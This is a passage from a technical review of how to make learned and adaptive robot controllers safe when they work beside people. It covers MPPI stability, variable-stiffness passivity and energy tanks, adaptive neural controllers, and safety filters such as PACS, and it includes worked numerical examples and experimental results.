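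Honda's survey lists closed-loop stability as an open problem, and the newest results solve parts of it. Lei and colleagues prove practical recurrence, which means that the state keeps returning to a neighbourhood of the target but may leave in between. Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Finite-Sample Closed-Loop Stability of Model Predictive Path Integral Control*, treat linear systems with Gaussian disturbances and no constraints. A standard formula gives the ideal command for such systems, and they analyse MPPI as that command plus a random error. They show that the expected distance from the target shrinks exponentially until it reaches a floor set by the disturbances, the sampling error and the chance of a bad batch of samples. The result holds over a finite time and only for runs that stay within a given region. Neither theorem covers collisions with a person on the way to the target.

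PAC ("probably approximately correct") bounds directly limit the probability of violations, with a stated confidence. *RL-Guided PAC-NMPC for Probabilistically-Safe Perception-Based Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2026) computes these bounds from sampled feedback policies and chooses a distribution of policies with good bounds. Each guarantee covers only one planning horizon. If the horizon were one second and the robot executed each plan to the end, a 1% bound per plan would allow up to a 25% chance of a violation over a 25-second task.

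A chance constraint requires the planner to keep the probability of a violation within a set limit. *Parameter-Robust MPPI for Safe Online Learning of Unknown Parameters* (2026) applies this to a robot with unknown physical parameters. The controller keeps a set of plausible values and updates them as the robot moves. It uses simulation and conformal prediction to check whether a plan satisfies all constraints with the required probability. This guarantee holds only if the plausible values come from the true distribution, and according to the paper, a poor approximation can lead to occasional violations. For example, the stated probability is unreliable if the robot's estimates of a payload centre on half a kilogram but the gripper holds two kilograms.

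Some methods use probabilities without guaranteeing them. Xue and colleagues include the predicted chance of hitting a pedestrian in the planner's cost function, so the planner can trade it against progress. *BC-MPPI* (2025) learns a probabilistic model of the constraints and uses it to steer the samples towards safe plans. Its low violation rate comes from tests in a quadrotor simulator.

Barrier conditions can apply to each sample or to the final command. Honda describes methods that correct every sampled sequence before computing its cost, either with barrier functions or by moving it into a region from which the robot can always return to safety. The averaged plan can still be unsafe after this correction, because samples that pass an obstacle on the left and samples that pass it on the right can average to a path through it. For most robot models, though, the averaged first command satisfies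 the barrier condition at the current state if all the sampled first commands do, because the condition is linear in the command.

Suppose a tool is 50 cm from a hand and must stay at least 30 cm away. Its approach speed may be at most 1 per second times the remaining 20 cm, or 20 cm/s. One sample approaches at that speed while moving left, and another does so while moving right. Their average heads straight for the hand at 20 cm/s, which the condition allows. The permitted speed falls towards zero as the tool nears the 30 cm limit, so the robot gets stuck there but doesn't hit a hand that keeps still. Applying the condition to the final command also works when the samples were bad, as long as the robot has an allowed command left and its model and sensors are accurate enough.

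### Evidence from work beside a person

In *COSMIK-MPPI*, Gursoy, Sabbah and colleagues (2026) built a sampling controller for a robot arm that shares its workspace with a person. Two webcams track the person, and capsules (cylinders with rounded ends) represent the robot, the furniture and the person's body.

Gursoy and colleagues mainly change how the controller treats collisions. If a simulation stops at a collision, the sequence stops accumulating cost and may end with a lower total than a safe one. They therefore turn costs into rewards and multiply each reward by a survival factor, which falls whenever the simulated arm comes too close to something. If the termination probability is 50% at three steps in a row, the third step keeps an eighth of its reward and each later step keeps at most an eighth. This reduces the influence of dangerous sequences without a very large penalty that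 someone has to tune.

In their tests, this controller completed every task and took a constant 22 milliseconds per plan. In simulated scenarios that they class as infeasible, it consistently avoided collisions, whereas plain MPPI did not. They also ran it on a real arm beside a person. These results are encouraging for collaborative robots, but they are observed rates, not guarantees. The survival factor changes only the weights of the samples, so it can't supply a safe sequence when the batch has none, and the controller still averages sequences that pass an obstacle on the left with those that pass it on the right.

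The simulated future can also differ from the real one. They report that the tracking system's joint angles are off by about 7° on average. An error of that size at the shoulder alone shifts the estimated position of a hand 60 cm away by about 7 cm. The system updates its estimate of the person's pose 20 times a second, so a hand moving at one metre per second travels 5 cm between updates, and the controller makes no explicit prediction of where the person will move. In the simulation, each robot joint accelerates exactly as commanded, and collisions appear only as overlapping capsules. The simulation therefore doesn't estimate how hard the arm would press on someone it touched, which is what power and force limiting restricts.

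## Controllers that change their stiffness or weights while running

Some controllers change the arm's stiffness many times a second, and others change the weights of a neural network during use. A proof for one fixed stiffness or one fixed set of weights doesn't apply to these controllers.

Suppose the tool that halves its deviation at each step now has an adjustable gain θ:

x⁺ = (1 − θ)x + w,  |w| ≤ 1.

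The earlier proof used θ = 0.5 and kept the tool within 2 cm of its path. The tool also stays within 2 cm for every θ from 0.5 to 1.5, even if θ changes at every step, because any step that starts within 2 cm of the path also ends within 2 cm. If θ drifts to 0.4, the deviation can approach 2.5 cm and the 2 cm guarantee no longer holds. A proof therefore still holds during adaptation if a single set or Lyapunov function works for every value the parameters can take, but a separate proof for each value is not enough.

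### Two stable springs that are unstable together

A 2 kg tool under impedance control, with a damping of 10 N·s/m, comes to rest after a disturbance if its stiffness is fixed at either 200 or 800 N/m. But if the controller uses 800 N/m whenever the tool moves towards its rest point and 200 N/m whenever it moves away, each swing is about 15% wider than the last, because the stiff spring speeds the tool up more than the soft one slows it down. Without damping, each swing would be twice as wide as the last.

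*Stability Considerations for Variable Impedance Control* (Kronander and Billard, 2016) points out that the standard stability analysis is invalid when stiffness or damping varies over time. In the paper's simulations, some variations made the arm unstable even when it touched nothing and only had to hold a position.

### Passivity

Contact makes stability harder to prove, because the person or object becomes part of the closed loop. Hogan's *Interaction Stability* gives the example of a controller that integrates its position error over time. A tool with mass m, spring stiffness k, damping b and integral gain c is stable only if bk > mc. A 2 kg tool is stable with k = 100 N/m, b = 40 N·s/m and c = 1,500 N/(m·s), but becomes unstable if someone's hand adds 1 kg to it.

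Hogan's remedy is to make the arm behave like a passive physical system, which cannot release more energy than it has stored or received. Connecting two passive systems cannot create energy, so the designer doesn't need a model of what the arm touches. A person is only approximately passive, though, because muscles supply energy.

For a spring and damper with a fixed rest point, the energy is E = ½mv² + ½Ke², where e is the displacement from the rest point. Differentiating it and inserting the control law gives

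dE/dt = F_ext·v − Bv² + ½(dK/dt)e².

The first term is the power that the outside world supplies, and the second is the power that damping removes. The third term is zero when stiffness is constant and negative when stiffness falls, so the arm is passive in both cases. When stiffness rises, the third term is positive, and the motors add energy beyond what the outside world supplies.

Moving the spring's rest point also changes its stored energy. If the rest point moves away from the tool at 5 cm/s while the tool lags 2 cm behind, an 800 N/m spring gains energy from this motion at 0.8 watts. A robot that does useful work needs this energy, but a passivity proof for a fixed rest point doesn't cover it.

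### How Diffusion-Based Impedance Learning lowers the stiffness

Geiger and colleagues' diffusion model learned to infer the spring's rest point from demonstrations. An operator wearing a headset moved a hand freely, and the tracked hand position set the rest point. The hand could move below the height of the table, but the tool stopped at the surface. Geiger and colleagues treat the gap between the rest point and the actual tool position as noise, which the network learns to remove using the measured forces and torques. After training on about 1.6 hours of demonstrations, the model reconstructed the rest point to within 0.9 mm on average.

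At run time, the controller uses the reconstructed rest point only in the energy balance introduced earlier. This balance lowers the baseline stiffness of 800 N/m by k = 2F/e on each axis.

Suppose the tool presses against an obstacle and the reconstructed displacement is 4 mm vertically and 3 mm sideways. If an 800 N/m spring is holding the tool still, the forces are 3.2 N and 2.4 N, and k is 1,600 N/m on both axes. This is twice the 800 N/m baseline because the balance multiplies the full force by the full displacement, whereas the force on a real spring builds up from zero. Subtracting all of k from the baseline would leave no stiffness.

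A directional factor prevents this. The total displacement is 5 mm, so the vertical axis has a share of 4/5 and the sideways axis 3/5. The controller applies only the remaining 1/5 and 2/5 of the reduction:

- vertical stiffness: 800 − 0.2 × 1,600 = 480 N/m,
- sideways stiffness: 800 − 0.4 × 1,600 = 160 N/m.

The arm stays stiffer in the direction to which the model assigns more importance and yields in the other. When Geiger and colleagues tried the method without this factor, the arm got stuck at the first obstacle and inserted none of the pegs in a separate assembly test, which is consistent with the calculation. With the factor, it crossed all three obstacles and inserted every peg. During the obstacle run, the stiffness on one axis fell to about 200 N/m.

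Because k depends on 1/e, it is sensitive to errors in e when the displacement is small. A 1 mm error in a 5 mm displacement changes k by 17 to 25%. The fixed limits of 0 and 800 N/m also do not restrict how quickly the stiffness changes.

### When the stiffness rises again

Geiger and colleagues state that their method is guaranteed to be passive while stiffness falls, but not generally when it rises back towards the baseline. Stiffness has to rise after each contact before the arm can press or insert something again.

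If the stiffness rises from K₁ to K₂ while the displacement stays at e, the stored energy grows from ½K₁e² to ½K₂e². The controller has added

ΔE = ½(K₂ − K₁)e².

For a rise from 200 to 800 N/m, this gives:

| Displacement | Energy added | Spring force before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 cm | 0.015 J | 1.4 N → 5.6 N |
| 1 cm | 0.03 J | 2 N → 8 N |
| 3 cm | 0.27 J | 6 N → 24 N |
| 5 cm | 0.75 J | 10 N → 40 N |

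Römer and colleagues' safety filter uses pain and injury thresholds of 0.265 J for a hand that is free to move away and 0.014 J for a clamped one. A single rise in stiffness at 3 cm therefore adds about as much energy as the free-hand limit and 19 times the clamped-hand limit. This comparison indicates scale but does not predict an injury, because the limits apply to the arm's kinetic energy in a collision and only part of the spring's energy becomes kinetic. If someone let go of the 2 kg tool at 3 cm, it would reach 0.6 m/s and 0.36 J without damping, but only 0.28 m/s and 0.08 J with a typical damping ratio of 0.7. The damped energy is below the free-hand limit but well above the clamped-hand limit.

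Lowering the stiffness can remove less energy than raising it again adds. Suppose the stiffness drops from 800 to 200 N/m at a displacement of 1 cm, a person then pushes the tool to 3 cm, and the stiffness returns to 800 N/m. The drop removes 0.03 J and the rise adds 0.27 J, so the controller has added a net 0.24 J on top of the person's work.

An arm can also release stored energy when its stiffness is constant. In Geiger and colleagues' comparison run, with stiffness held at 800 N/m, the tool stopped at the first obstacle while the target position kept moving along the planned path, stretching the virtual spring. When the tool came free, it accelerated until it reached the 0.24 m/s speed limit, and the robot shut down.

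### Energy tanks

An energy tank is a running total of energy kept by the control software. Energy removed by damping adds to the total, and every increase in stiffness draws on it. If the total reaches its lower limit, the stiffness cannot rise further until damping adds more. In *A Tank-Based Approach to Impedance Control with Variable Stiffness* (2013), Ferraguti, Secchi and Fantuzzi tested the method on a seven-joint arm that reproduced a surgeon's puncturing motion, varying its stiffness with the layer of tissue. In *An Energy Tank-Based Interactive Control Architecture for Autonomous and Teleoperated Robotic Surgery* (2015), Ferraguti, Preda and colleagues developed the approach for surgical robots.

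Cufino, Mariniello and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-guided Adaptive Stiffening for Visuomotor Policies under Unknown Resistance*, use an energy tank in the controller beneath an unmodified flow-matching policy. Their arm has to overcome resistance, such as when it pushes a nut along a tight rail. If the tool moves at less than a quarter of the commanded speed for 0.4 seconds, the controller adds stiffness in the direction of the policy's current action chunk. It keeps the extra stiffness while the tool advances and removes it once the policy stops commanding motion in that direction.

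Turning a directional spring also injects energy. Suppose a spring has an extra 600 N/m of stiffness along one axis and the tool is displaced 3 cm at right angles to that axis, so the extra stiffness stores no energy. If the controller turns the stiff axis by 90°, the extra stiffness now stores 0.27 J, although the tool has not moved. Cufino and colleagues avoid this by keeping the direction fixed while the extra stiffness is on.

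Their tank starts with 3 J and has a lower limit of 0.1 J, so it holds enough energy for ten stiffness increases of 0.27 J each without being refilled. In the experiments it never fell below 1.88 J, so the limit never took effect and the trials didn't show how well the robot works when it does. The slow stiffening helped keep the tank above its limit, since the extra stiffness takes at least 7.5 seconds to reach its maximum, which is 2,000 N/m in the pushing task.

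Cufino and colleagues prove that the added layer injects no more net energy than the tank holds. The proof requires an exact model of the arm, a passive controller underneath, a fixed stiffening direction and a rest point that stays still during contact. In practice, the policy keeps moving the rest point. Cufino and colleagues treat this motion as an external input and cap the position error at 5 cm, so the theorem covers the layer but not the whole closed loop.

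Even a complete passivity proof would not guarantee gentle contact. The tank's initial 3 J is more than 200 times Römer and colleagues' limit for a clamped hand, and passivity does not restrict how quickly or where the arm releases that energy. Choosing the tank's size is therefore a safety decision, but a smaller tank will interrupt more tasks. Across both tasks, the layer raised the success rate from 52% to 90%, but successful pushing trials took a median of 65 seconds instead of 45. Cufino and colleagues exclude tasks with unmodelled obstacles, and the same mechanism would make the arm press harder if a person's forearm blocked the tool.

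### Limits on how the stiffness changes

Kronander and Billard's remedy is a condition that links the stiffness and its rate of change to the damping. It doesn't depend on the arm's current position or speed, so engineers can check a stiffness schedule before the robot moves. A simple version for one direction with constant damping follows from the function

V = ½m(v + αe)² + ½Ke²,  with α = B/m.

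Without outside forces and with a fixed rest point, dV/dt = −(αK − ½dK/dt)e². V therefore never grows as long as

dK/dt ≤ 2(B/m)K.

For the 2 kg tool with a damping of 10 N·s/m, the stiffness may grow by at most ten times its current value per second, so going from 200 to 800 N/m must take at least 0.14 seconds. In the earlier example with the growing oscillation, the stiffness broke this limit by jumping between the two values.

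In *Residual Compliant Policy*, Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2026) apply Kronander and Billard's condition to a learned policy. The policy chooses between only two stiffness levels and switches between them along a predefined curve that is gradual enough to satisfy the condition. The researchers chose two fixed levels over continuous adaptation because the transitions are easy to schedule. When they moved, shoved or replaced the objects that the robot had to flip, it succeeded in 35 of 40 trials, compared with 33 of 40 for a version that adjusted its stiffness continuously. They also argue that continuous adaptation is unnecessary because their objects, unlike a human partner, do not vary in compliance. Their result may therefore not carry over to a robot that hands things to people.

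Another approach finds a proof for the whole range of stiffness values. San-Miguel, Alenyà and Puig (2022), in *Automated Off-line Generation of Stable Variable Impedance Controllers According to Performance Specifications*, generate such controllers before the robot runs, including for parameters that depend on the force a person exerts. They describe the varying controller by a set of systems at the limits of its operating range. For the 2 kg tool, these limits are 200 and 800 N/m. With a damping of 28 N·s/m, the function

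V = 300e² + 14ev + v²

changes at the rate −7Ke² + (404 − K)ev − 14v². This is negative for every nonzero state at both limits. Since K enters linearly, it is also negative for every stiffness in between, and V falls however fast the stiffness changes. The price is more damping. At 10 N·s/m no Lyapunov function could cover arbitrary changes, because the earlier example shows that some of them make the tool unstable.

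Thelenberg and Ott (2024), in *On Handling Variable Stiffness Parameters in Compliance Control via MPC*, instead compute the stiffness and damping by online optimisation, using the desired values only as a reference. Geiger and colleagues suggest adding passive impedance shaping from earlier work to enforce passivity in their own system. With either remedy, the arm may not get the stiffness the network computed, and a task that needs that stiffness may take longer or fail.

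A stability condition also does not limit the force on a person. If someone holds the tool 3 cm from its rest point, raising the stiffness from 200 to 800 N/m quadruples the force on their hand, even if the controller remains stable.

### Stiffness predicted from images

*VIDP* (Khalil, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) trains a diffusion policy to predict both motion and stiffness from camera images and the tool's recent poses. The robot has no force sensor, and the demonstrations contain only motions, so the method infers stiffness from how much these motions vary. It assigns high stiffness where the demonstrators all followed nearly the same path and low stiffness where their paths differed.

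The method sets the stiffness in each direction by scaling the inverse of the variance to the permitted stiffness range. Suppose the range is 400 to 1,200 N/m, and the demonstrated paths have a standard deviation of 2 mm in the most consistent direction and 10 mm in the least consistent one. A direction with a standard deviation of 4 mm then gets a stiffness of 575 N/m. To keep object positions from distorting the variances, Khalil and colleagues measure each motion relative to landmarks such as the hole or the pulley, and separate nearby motions that go in opposite directions.

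Khalil and colleagues recognise that sudden stiffness changes can destabilise the arm, and they use a moving average to smooth the stiffness profiles in the training data, but not the network's live output. A separate procedure keeps successive action chunks consistent while the robot runs, but it does not enforce a stability condition. They give no proof of stability or passivity. The network outputs a matrix factor U and the controller computes the stiffness as UᵀU, which rules out negative stiffness but doesn't by itself impose an upper limit.

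Smoothing the live output would help but not make the arm passive. At a fixed displacement of 3 cm, raising the stiffness from 200 to 800 N/m adds 0.27 J whether it takes 5 milliseconds or 5 seconds. The slower rise reduces the average power from 54 watts to 0.05 watts, which leaves more time for damping to dissipate the energy and for the person to respond.

The experiments nevertheless show why engineers want variable stiffness. In 20 trials per method and task, VIDP succeeded 80% of the time at inserting a peg, 70% at fitting a belt around a pulley and 75% at routing a cable. On the same tasks, a fixed stiffness of 1,200 N/m succeeded 80%, 35% and 0% of the time, and a fixed stiffness of 400 N/m succeeded 15%, 40% and 60% of the time. Khalil and colleagues report that the method struggles when the camera cannot see the contact. A hand trapped behind a workpiece would be such a case, and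 the robot has no force measurements it could use to detect the hand.

The policy in *Imp-ACT* (Zanetti, Sirintuna and colleagues, 2026) takes force measurements as input. It predicts one stiffness value along the current direction of motion and keeps the stiffness in the other two directions at 200 N/m. While the robot wiped a whiteboard, the predicted stiffness peaked at an average of 547 N/m. The peak contact force averaged 43 N, compared with 94 N for a controller fixed at 1,000 N/m. But the stiff axis turns whenever the motion changes direction, so the controller can inject energy both when it stiffens and when the axis turns. Zanetti and colleagues leave to future work a filter that would regulate this energy and the conditions for stable contact.

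### Weights that change during use

A variable stiffness is one number or a small matrix, while a neural adaptive controller may change thousands of weights, usually to compensate for forces missing from the robot's model, such as friction or an unknown payload. In Lyapunov-based adaptation, the designer chooses the rule for updating the weights so that the stability proof holds whatever the correct weights are.

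In one direction, let e now be the deviation from the desired path and combine it with its rate of change into r = de/dt + Λe, with a positive constant Λ. Suppose the unknown force is Wφ(x) + ε, where φ is a known function, W the ideal weight and ε a small remainder. The controller subtracts its current estimate Ŵφ(x) and adds a correction −cr. The error then follows

m·dr/dt = −cr + (W − Ŵ)φ + ε.

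The proof uses the function V = ½mr² + (W − Ŵ)²/(2η), which contains the tracking error and the error in the weight. The update rule dŴ/dt = ηrφ cancels the term with the unknown weight and leaves

dV/dt = −cr² + rε.

V falls whenever |r| is larger than the maximum possible |ε| divided by c, and this holds without knowing W. But when the remainder ε is nonzero, the weights can drift even while the error stays small, so designers add a term that gradually reduces the influence of old values or keep the weights within fixed limits.

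In 1996, Lewis and colleagues proved that a controller using a network with one hidden layer keeps a robot arm's tracking error bounded. In 2022, Patil and colleagues extended real-time updates to every layer of a deep network. They proved that the tracking error converges to zero and tested the method in simulation. Such proofs assume that the desired path is smooth, the controller can measure the state, and the network can approximate the unknown forces well enough in the region where the robot operates. The last assumption is less likely to hold when the robot meets a sudden contact force.

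The bound also grows with the initial error in the weights. With m = 2 kg, η = 200 N/m, Λ = 10 per second, φ = 1 and no remainder, if the tool starts on its path and the estimate is wrong by 5 N, the theorem limits the deviation to 2.5 cm. If the estimate is wrong by 20 N, the limit is 10 cm. A 10 cm limit may be of little use in a crowded workspace, although the tracking error still converges to zero.

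Accurate tracking doesn't prevent collisions. If the desired path passes through someone's forearm, a smaller tracking error means a harder push. Suppose a person holds the tool 2 cm from a stationary target. Then r = 0.2 m/s, and the update rule increases the commanded force by 40 N every second until it reaches a limit. The controller compensates for the person's resistance as it would for friction. An obstacle-avoidance proof has to cover the desired path as well as the tracking error, and a contact-force proof has to bound the adaptive force too.

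### Checking a network again after an update

The update rule above comes with its own proof. If a controller is instead fine-tuned in the ordinary way, the safety limit proved beforehand still holds only if that proof left enough margin for the change in weights.

Suppose an update changes the simple tool's controller from u = −0.5x to u = −0.48x. With pushes of up to 1 cm, the deviation can now approach 2.08 cm, so the 2 cm guarantee no longer holds, but a 5 cm safety limit still does. The 5 cm limit holds after any update that keeps the next deviation to at most 0.8 times the current one plus the push. An engineer could therefore verify a range of weights in advance and confine adaptation to it. The verifier would treat the weights as additional uncertain inputs. In a large network, this adds thousands of uncertain numbers, which quickly loosens the bounds.

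Incremental verification reuses work from the previous proof, because many of the branch-and-bound splits used to verify the old network also help verify a slightly changed one. In 2023, Ugare and colleagues reported average speed-ups of 3.8 times on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks and 2.4 times on image classifiers, compared with verifying from scratch. These checks cover a single pass through a network, not a robot's closed loop.

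If the same 3.8-fold speed-up applied to CORA's 412-second proof for the mobile robot, re-verification would take 108 seconds. In that time, a controller that updated its weights every 5 milliseconds would change them more than 21,000 times. Incremental verification therefore suits occasional updates, with the old controller running until the new one is verified.

The changeover also needs a check. The arm's current state must lie inside the set for which the new proof holds, and frequent switching between controllers can cause the same instability as switching between springs. The simplest time to switch is when the arm is at rest and its virtual spring is unloaded, because at zero displacement even a jump in stiffness from 200 to 800 N/m adds no energy.

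## Safety monitors that override an unverified policy

A policy is hard to prove safe if it has millions of weights, draws random samples or changes while it runs. A separate safety filter avoids this difficulty by checking each motion the policy proposes and slowing or stopping the robot if it cannot show that the motion is safe. The proof covers the filter, the arm's ability to brake and the places a person could move to while it brakes, but not the policy itself.

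### The inductive argument

The filter lets the robot execute a short piece of motion only after verifying that piece together with a complete stop that follows it. If the check fails, the robot carries out the last stop that the filter verified.

Safety then follows by induction. The robot starts at rest, which is assumed to be safe. Suppose that at some control step it has a verified stop available from its current state. The filter appends a stop to the next piece of the policy's motion and checks the two together. If they pass, the robot executes the piece and can use the appended stop at the next step. If they fail, it executes the first part of the old stop and can use the rest at the next step. Either way it still has a verified stop, and once it is at rest it can stay there.

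The old stop remains valid even if the person has moved since the filter checked it, because the check covered every position the person could reach by the time the arm stands still, not only the position the sensors measured.

This argument does not depend on the policy's weights, noise or camera images. The robot brakes if the network outputs a dangerous motion, because the check fails, and also if the network crashes, because there is no new motion to check.

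*Human-Robot Gym* (2023), a simulation benchmark for robots that learn by trial and error near people, relies on the same induction. In contact mode, its filter slows the arm to 5 mm/s before any contact, which is safe but very slow. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) allows higher speeds with a filter called SARA shield, which uses separate energy limits for different body parts.

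### From an action chunk to a verified stop

Römer and colleagues extend this approach to diffusion policies. Their filter, PACS, is path-consistent: the arm brakes along the path it was going to take anyway, as a train brakes on its track. It works as follows:

1. The policy outputs an action chunk, which on the real robot is a list of changes in joint angles. Adding them up from the current angles gives a list of waypoints.
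2. A planner computes the fastest motion through these waypoints that respects the joints' limits on speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes).
3. Up to 1,000 times a second, the filter reads the person's measured position, takes the next short piece of the planned motion and appends a full stop along the same path.
4. It computes the region that each robot link could occupy during this motion and the region that each part of the person's body could occupy. The robot's region includes its tracking error, and the person's region grows with time.
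5. For each short time interval until the stop, it checks whether the two regions overlap. Where they do, the arm's kinetic energy must be at most T_safe.
6. If every interval passes, the robot executes the piece. If any interval fails, it continues with the last verified stop, and it resumes the planned motion when the check passes again.

The planner needs about 5 milliseconds per chunk of actions, and a filter step takes 0.20 milliseconds on average. Earlier filters of this type accepted only a single goal at which the robot comes to rest, so given a chunk, they would have made the arm halt at every waypoint or skip some.

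Suppose a tool moves towards a hand at 0.5 m/s and can brake at 2.5 m/s². It needs 0.2 seconds and 5 cm to stop. A hand moving at up to 1.6 m/s can cover 32 cm in that time. A sensor delay of 50 milliseconds adds 8 cm, and a measurement error adds another 2 cm. Under speed and separation monitoring, the tool therefore has to start braking when the measured distance is 47 cm. Under power and force limiting, it only has to slow down enough before contact becomes possible. With an effective mass of 4.3 kg and the energy limits that Römer and colleagues use for a hand, this gives:

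| Situation | Energy limit | Speed limit at contact | Braking starts at |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contact with a moving arm | 0 J | 0 m/s | 47 cm |
| Contact that could clamp the hand | 0.014 J | 0.08 m/s | 42 cm |
| Contact with a hand free to move away | 0.265 J | 0.35 m/s | 22 cm |

Treating every contact as possible clamping would be safe but slow, so SARA shield checks whether it can rule clamping out. A table and a robot link can clamp a hand only if the hand can reach the table, the gap between link and table is no wider than the hand, and some part of the link is moving towards the table. If the filter can rule out any of these conditions, it applies the higher limit. The filter has to check the whole link, because the point closest to the table may be moving away while another point moves towards it. If two hands might lie on top of each other, the filter adds their thicknesses and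 uses the lower of their limits.

Thumm and colleagues measured how much work the robot loses. They recorded six people doing five tabletop tasks next to a stationary robot, then simulated the robot's pick-and-place motion alongside the recordings. A robot that stopped whenever anyone came within 1.17 m of its base completed 6.8% of its normal motion. Stopping at the last safe moment raised this to 59.2%, and energy limits that treat every contact as clamping raised it to 82.3% with a blunt tool. Adding the clamping check raised it to 92.6%. The people in the recordings were not reacting to a moving arm, but two of the filters gave similar results on a real robot beside a person.

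### Experiments with PACS

Römer and colleagues describe their tests, on a Franka FR3 arm, as the first provably safe deployment of diffusion policies for tasks that involve people. In the sorting task, the robot put red blocks into a box while a person took green ones from the same table, and the arm had to be at rest wherever contact was possible. In the handover task, it took a block from a moving hand, under the energy limits in the table above. In the feeding task, it placed a fork with food in a mouth and withdrew it. The energy limit for feeding was 0.001 J, because the fork could hit an eye. For an effective mass of 4.3 kg, this corresponds to a speed of about 2 cm/s.

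They ran each condition 30 times:

| Task and policy | Success without filter | Success with PACS | Share of time in violation without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, diffusion | 0.77 | 0.80 | 67% |
| Handover, diffusion | 1.00 | 0.97 | 32% |
| Handover, SmolVLA | 0.77 | 0.80 | 41% |
| Feeding, diffusion | 0.63 | 0.63 | 85% |
| Average | 0.79 | 0.80 | 56% |

SmolVLA is a small vision-language-action model that takes camera images and a written instruction and generates actions by flow matching. It performed poorly on the other two tasks, probably because they require more precision.

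The filter hardly changed task success, since a difference of 0.03 is one run out of 30. But every run without the filter violated the safety constraint at some point, and no run with it did.

A violation means that contact was possible while the arm had too much energy, not that the robot hit someone. Unfiltered policies could hardly have avoided violations, since the limit depends on where a person might move next, and demonstrations do not contain that information. PACS enforces the limit by design, so its lack of violations mainly confirms that the software works in real time. An independent test would measure contact forces, which Römer and colleagues do not report for these tasks.

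The measured feeding runs used a printed face with a cut-out mouth. A real person took part only in a separate qualitative test, which the researchers filmed. In that test, the arm slowed as it approached and moved the fork carefully, but there are no success or violation rates.

The simulation experiments used three standard tasks (lifting a cube, placing a can and fitting a square nut onto a peg), each with a moving ball added and each run 100 times. The "single-action" version of PACS plans a new motion for each action instead of one for the whole chunk of actions.

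| Method | Cube | Can | Nut | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual controller, no filter | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| PACS planner, braking switched off | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| Barrier-function filter | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Single-action, no contact allowed | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| Single-action, energy limit | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| PACS, no contact allowed | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
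| PACS, energy limit | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.72 |

Braking itself barely reduced the average success rate here, but the planner lowered it from 0.91 to 0.70. Römer and colleagues attribute this mainly to inaccuracies in converting tool positions to joint angles. Their real-world policies output joint angles directly and did not have this problem. In the sorting task without a person nearby, the planner cut the average duration from 25.2 to 21.7 seconds and left the success rate at 0.93.

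### Braking or swerving

In the sorting task with a person, PACS succeeded in 80% of runs and a barrier-function filter in 43%. The barrier filter replaces the policy's command with the nearest one that satisfies the barrier condition. Close to a person, the replacement often points sideways or backwards, so the arm leaves its path. The policy then receives joint angles and images unlike those in its 50 demonstrations, and its next chunk of actions may be useless. Römer and colleagues plotted the tool's paths and found that the barrier filter often pushed the arm outside the region the demonstrations covered. Some runs recovered after a few seconds, and others failed.

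Braking along the path keeps the arm in positions familiar to the policy, but the slower movement could be unfamiliar. For this reason, the policies on the real robot receive images and joint angles but no velocities. A single image looks much the same whether the arm is moving at 10 or 50 cm/s. In the simulated tests, the policy could have inferred speed because it received positions from two successive time steps, yet braking still did no visible harm.

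This explanation fits the results, but the comparison includes only one barrier filter, which Singletary and colleagues developed for food preparation. A policy whose training data included evasive movements might also handle sideways corrections better.

The drawback of braking is that if someone rests a forearm across the planned path, PACS keeps the robot waiting until the forearm moves, while a barrier filter may steer the robot around it. Römer and colleagues leave replanning around such obstacles to future work.

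### What the proof assumes

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, concludes that formal checks can give strong guarantees, but only where their criteria, state estimates and assumptions about the dynamics fit the task. A stopping filter's guarantee therefore depends on assumptions about the person, the sensors, the arm, the injury limits and the stop itself.

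Thumm and colleagues assume that no body part approaches the robot faster than 1.6 m/s, a value from a standard on approach speeds. PACS also uses an acceleration limit. SaRA, a software tool that Schepp and colleagues published in 2022, turns such limits into the regions that the filter checks, but it cannot check whether the limits are right. Recordings of people doing the actual job could at least reveal a limit that is too low. If someone grabs at a falling part at 3 m/s, their hand can travel 60 cm during the 0.2-second stop instead of 32 cm, and may reach the robot arm while it is still moving fast.

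The speed limit determines where the person could be, but not how hard they might hit the robot. Thumm and colleagues separately assume that people don't move into contact that hurts. If a hand with an effective mass of 0.6 kg hits a stationary arm of 4.3 kg at 1.6 m/s, the impact energy is about 0.67 J, more than the 0.49 J they allow for blunt contact with a hand. A filter that stops the robot could not prevent this, because the arm is already still.

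The error and delay in the person's measured position must stay within known limits. The SARA shield experiments used a motion-capture system, which is more accurate than most workplaces can expect. An engineer can check a cheaper tracker by comparing it with such a system in the lighting, clothing and postures the job involves. In the webcam system of Gursoy and colleagues, an average joint-angle error at the shoulder alone shifted the estimated hand position by about 7 cm. A monitor designed for a 2 cm error would then start braking up to 5 cm too late.

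The arm has to stay within a known distance of its planned motion, including while it brakes. To find this distance using reachset conformance, engineers record the real arm's motion and enlarge the disturbance set in the model until the model's reachable set contains every recorded measurement. In the earlier model x⁺ = 0.5x + w, if the deviation goes from 1 cm to 0.9 cm in one step, the disturbance must have been 0.4 cm. If this is the largest disturbance in the recordings, the set |w| ≤ 0.4 covers all of them, and a deviation that starts within 0.8 cm stays within 0.8 cm.

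The recordings establish the bound only for the conditions the engineers recorded. If a heavier payload raises the largest disturbance to 0.7 cm, the deviation can approach 1.4 cm, and the arm may leave the region the filter checked. Thumm et al. and Römer et al. both point to methods of this kind but assume the bound in their own work.

**The energy limits.** Some of the values that Thumm and colleagues use, in joules, are:

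| Shape of the robot part | Hand, clamped | Hand, free | Chest, clamped | Chest, free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 0.49 | 0.49 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Wedge | 0.05 | 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Edge | 0.02 | 0.375 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Sheet | 0.11 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.5 |

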